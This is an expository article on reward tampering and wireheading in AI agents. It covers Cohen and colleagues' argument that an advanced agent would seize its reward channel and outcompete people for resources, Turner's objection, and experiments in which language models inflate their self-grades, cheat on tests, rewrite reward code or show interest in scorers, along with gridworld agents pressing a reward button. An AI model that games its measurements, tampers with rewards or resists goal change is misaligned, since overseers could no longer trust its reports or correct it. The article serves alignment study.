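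Universal AI still has a place in DeepMind's thinking about the distant future. Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI, but devote about four of the roughly forty pages of their main text to it. They give more space to four ways AI might develop beyond the human level: larger systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents working together, and AI that improves itself.

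## Do the results about ideal agents hold for trained systems?

Hutter's school proved its results for agents that plan perfectly, whereas DeepMind's researchers worked with neural networks that learn by trial and error. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) made the strongest case that the older warnings also apply to advanced systems people might build. Michael Cohen of the University of Oxford had earlier designed the boxed agent BoMAI with Hutter. The paper's argument uses an idealised agent but doesn't depend on the universal prior or unlimited computing power. It concludes that an advanced agent that learns its goal from what it observes has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

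### A reward can mean two things

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent seeks a high number in its percept and only has to learn that it can fake one. Cohen and his co-authors start with an agent that doesn't know what its reward refers to. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, illustrates this with a "magic box" that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number it reads as its reward.

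Two hypotheses fit this experience. The box hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. Both predict the same reward while the camera has a clear view of the box, so experience gathered this way never changes their relative probability. An agent that starts out 99% sure of the box hypothesis will still be 99% sure after a million such rewards.

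The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward matches the paper, the box hypothesis is wrong, and the agent then tries to maximise the number the camera reads. No observation can rule out the camera hypothesis, because every reward arrives through the camera. If the designers took the paper away and punished the agent with a reward of 0, they would have to send the 0 through the same channel, so the camera hypothesis would still fit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never distinguish a message about what people want from the thing the message refers to.

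The test can be worthwhile even for an agent that considers the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If that hypothesis is true, the paper raises the reward to 1 in each of the *N* remaining steps, a gain of 0.4*N*. If it is false, the agent loses at most one step's reward. The test is therefore worth trying when

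$$
0.01\times 0.4N \;>\; 0.99\times 0.6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N>148.5
$$

An agent with 1,000 steps left would hold up the paper, and an agent with 100 steps left would not.

### The six assumptions

| | Assumption | Why the argument needs it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It has to think of the camera hypothesis | A system that never considers where reward comes from |
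| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It has to see that the test is worthwhile | An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions, or one that imitates people |
| 3 | It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | Otherwise no affordable test would be worthwhile | An agent that knows only a small artificial world |
| 4 | The test is possible, and cheap under both hypotheses | It has to run the test | An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or has stopped learning |
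| 5 | An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | It has to be able to seize its reward channel | A sealed room such as BoMAI's |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | People have to be unable to stop it | AI that never becomes that capable |

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on what the agent has experienced. Cohen gives the example of an agent that has only seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board, and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than "the world is the Earth, which contains a computer that simulates chess, and reward comes from a memory cell in that computer". If the longer description needed 100 extra bits, the universal prior would give it about 2<sup>−100</sup> times the weight of the shorter one. By the calculation above,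 the agent would then need about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> remaining steps before a test was worth one step's reward. An agent that works in an office or a factory already needs a model of a world with computers and cameras in it, so the camera hypothesis adds much less to its description. Cohen expects most advanced agents to be like this, partly because developers will start them off with ready-made models of the world.

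The last two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still reduce the chance that someone will interrupt the supply, just as Ring and Orseau's agent with a delusion box ended up protecting its own code. More energy would always help a little. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

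The argument is not a theorem. Four of its six assumptions are only claims about what is likely or probable. If each of the six independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. Cohen thought the second, third and fourth were the most likely to fail in some advanced systems.

A designer can also make one of them fail on purpose. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted planning, imitation of people, quantilisation, risk aversion, and inferring goals from human behavior, and raise concerns about each. Short-sighted planning, for example, makes the test not worth running, but some developers will want agents that can carry out long plans.

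### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that seeks reward at all. AIXI chooses its actions by the reward it predicts, but reward has a different role in training a neural network. After an action *a* in situation *s*, a simple learning rule called REINFORCE changes the network's weights θ by

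$$
\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)
$$

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is a running average of earlier rewards, and α sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. The rule therefore makes the network more likely to repeat whatever it did before an above-average reward. The training program uses *r* in this calculation, but the network may never receive *r* or contain anything that represents it.

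Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it picks up litter. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise litter and move towards it. If the robot later finds a button that delivers the same reward without any litter, it may ignore the button. Turner concluded that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

Turner rejects the premise that the agent chooses its actions based on the reward it predicts, but it is not obvious which assumption this denies. An agent could form excellent hypotheses about its reward channel, as Assumption 1 requires, and still not care about reward. Similarly, a monk may understand that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug. Cohen considers the premise part of Assumption 1, though he grants that the wording doesn't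 make this clear. Turner's objection is also relevant to Assumption 3, because a robot that cares only about litter behaves as if it were certain that reward refers to litter.

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that gets fifty tries at each of many unfamiliar video games. To do well in the later tries, it has to use the early ones to find out what earns points. Any agent that succeeds must therefore form hypotheses about where reward comes from and act on them, whether for the sake of reward or for some other reason. Having learned that this strategy works, the agent would probably use it elsewhere too.

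Turner's side answered that people also work out how to score points in a new game, but they don't spend their lives stimulating the reward centres of their brains. Cohen thinks this comparison proves little, because people have instincts they didn't learn from reward, such as sexual attraction. His reply also limits his own argument, because developers train a language model to predict text before they train it with rewards, so it doesn't get all its aims from reward either.

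Another reply to Turner is that training will favour reward-seekers. Where reward and the intended task differ, a network that pursues reward earns more of it, so the learning rule should strengthen that pursuit. But this happens only if the network tries the actions that reveal the difference. If the litter robot never presses the button, training can't reinforce pressing it. Similarly, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can fail to try the actions that would show its prior is wrong. This defence of Turner's view works best when reward and task almost always agree during training, and designers can't count on that.

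An agent that doesn't care about reward might still seize the reward channel. Future rewards will change its network, and it may want to stop them from changing its goals. The realistic agent described by Everitt and his co-authors would want the same. Turner's objection removes the desire for reward as a motive for tampering, but not this one. The objection also hardly applies to systems that choose actions by calculating expected reward, as AIXI does.

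Given this dispute, the definition of reinforcement learning can't settle whether a trained agent will seek reward, so experiments have to. Turner has become less confident since 2022. He had argued that, to become a reward-seeker, an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could know what reward was. He no longer relies on that argument, because language models have already read about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward-seeker by itself. He says he would be proved wrong by a system that, more than 70% of the time in a wide range of tasks, prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

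### Language models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control their own reward. They trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence.

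They compared three set-ups. In the control, the reward was an external score of the model's answer. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, the reward was the model's own grade. The last two versions used identical prompts, so any difference between these versions must come from the link between grade and reward.

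Their theory predicts that the best policy in the selfgrade version is for the agent to always give itself full marks, as long as honest work is expected to earn less than the maximum. This is Ring and Orseau's result for an agent certain that the delusion box exists.

In the summarisation task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while the external score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation by subtracting the external score from the model's grade. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37. Some of the other 0.55 may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so even a reasonable summary can score far below 1. For film reviews,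 inflation was only about 0.20 with the link to reward and almost zero without it.

Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and good grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this set-up, so Mistral may simply have kept a skill that training did not penalize.

In this experiment the models changed the measurement itself, as the theory of ideal agents predicts. They did not have to discover how, because the experimenters made the grade an ordinary part of the output. There is also no sign that the models planned to obtain reward. A high grade always brought a high reward, so REINFORCE made high grades more probable, as Turner's account also predicts. The experiment supports the conclusion both sides share, that training will reinforce tampering wherever models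 can easily stumble on it, but it doesn't show which side is right.

Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation in the two tasks with clear answers. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### Cheating, tampering and wanting reward

A harder test is whether a model will tamper with its reward when nobody has trained it to. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model had not practised rewriting this code, but it did so in some trials, well under 1% of them. The low rate is evidence that the model was not planning for reward itself, because an agent that planned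 for reward and understood the code would have rewritten it nearly every time.

Cheating in more recent systems has mostly meant exploiting a flawed task, as the boat that circled in a lagoon did. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Such a model passes the tests without solving the problem, although making failing tests report success comes close to changing the measurement. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that its estimate of the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In August METR reported that agents in another evaluation had taken an interest in how the scorer worked. That interest concerns the measurement, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted reward for its own sake.

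A model's written reasoning rarely establishes its motive. If a model writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward", it may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training texts, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. Turner's test avoids this problem by making the model choose between the task and the reward. Neither the self-grading experiment nor METR's findings involved that choice.

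### A trained agent that did worse than the ideal one

Trained systems can also fail where an ideal agent would succeed. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with small neural networks in simulated grids. In the main grid, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It gets almost 1 point for a quick solution, plus a smaller reward modelled on biological drives such as hunger.

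The agent has three needs, for new views, for picking up objects and for opening doors, and each need starts at 0.5. Let *D* be the sum of the squares of the three needs. The needs grow with time, and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which *D* falls. Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[D_t-D_{t+1}\bigr]=D_0-D_T\;\le\;3\times 0.5^2=0.75
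$$

Some agents also had a "button", an action that reset all their needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75 immediately, but pressing it can never earn more than that. An agent that also solves the task earns much more. The median shortest solution takes 17 of the 640 available steps, which is worth about 0.98 for the task alone. In the settings with a button, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid and found a route worth at least 1.46 in every one. The best routes he found use the button once or twice and then solve the task.

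The trained agents did not behave like that. Each one trained for two million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

| Grid | Runs that learned the task without the button | Runs that learned it with the button |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents with a button kept acting almost at random, so they can hardly have been planning to obtain reward. An agent that picks at random among the seven available actions presses the button about once every seven steps, which is probably enough to collect much of the capped reward without learning anything. In one comparison, the agent learned the task in 11 of 20 runs from the task reward alone, but in only 1 of 20 when it also had the extra reward and the button. After a change that subtracted 0.1 points for each press, the agent learned the task in every run.

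These agents changed the measurement, but not for the reason the theory gives. Assumption 2 fails for them because they didn't weigh what they would gain or lose by learning about the rest of the grid. In this study, that weakness made them more prone to wireheading, although a designer might hope it would make them less so. Because the agents were harmless as well as useless, their failure doesn't support the last two of the six assumptions. Metoyer's study is a single-author preprint about very small networks, and he worked out what the best policy would earn only after the experiments. He had registered 23 hypotheses beforehand and reports that 9 were not supported.

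The closest parallel he knows of among language models comes from Çağatan and Zhao, who trained models in text gridworlds with reinforcement learning. The models settled on strategies that brought some reward before they had found safer ones. Adding randomness to the models' actions didn't help, because a little had no effect and a lot made training unstable. In one of the gridworlds, however, cheating also earned more of the training reward, so a perfect planner would have cheated as well.

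Orseau's worry about an agent that stares at a detuned television also has a counterpart in trained systems. Yuri Burda and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded for surprising observations, and gave it a noisy television and an action for changing the channel. According to Metoyer's summary, the television drastically slowed the agent's learning, although the agent sometimes learned the task eventually.

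### AIXI without a reward

Cohen's argument needs a reward whose meaning is uncertain, so another response is to build agents that have no reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument as a reason for extending AIXI to general utility functions. Their agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility,

$$
\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\bigl[u(h)\bigr],
$$

where ξ is the universal mixture of environments and *h* is the entire history, which may be infinite or may stop.

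The utility function has to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*, and 0 if it never does. Acting one step later always gives more utility (0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100), but an agent that waits forever gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy.

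Programs that stop producing percepts leave some probability unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of assigning it and assumes the worst one.

The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

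| How the agent values an ended interaction | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As death, with nothing afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the lowest possible reward | 1 | 4/3 |

The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst still expects a reward of 1 at every step after the interaction ends. It therefore takes the risk, but an agent that expects to die doesn't. If the possible rewards included 0 and none were negative, the two interpretations would give the same values.

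This work only partly weakens Cohen and colleagues' case. An agent whose designers have fixed its utility function has no reward to misread, so the ambiguity between box and camera doesn't arise in that form. But the function still depends on the history of actions and percepts, so the agent may be able to satisfy it with false observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. Knowledge-seeking agents belong to the same general class but have less to gain from faking observations. The outcome therefore depends on which function the designer chooses, and Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about which choices are safe.

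We can also learn little from the extension about the systems companies train today. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train leading AI systems mainly to predict text, and then add reinforcement learning. Neither method lets a developer write a utility function and install it in the network.
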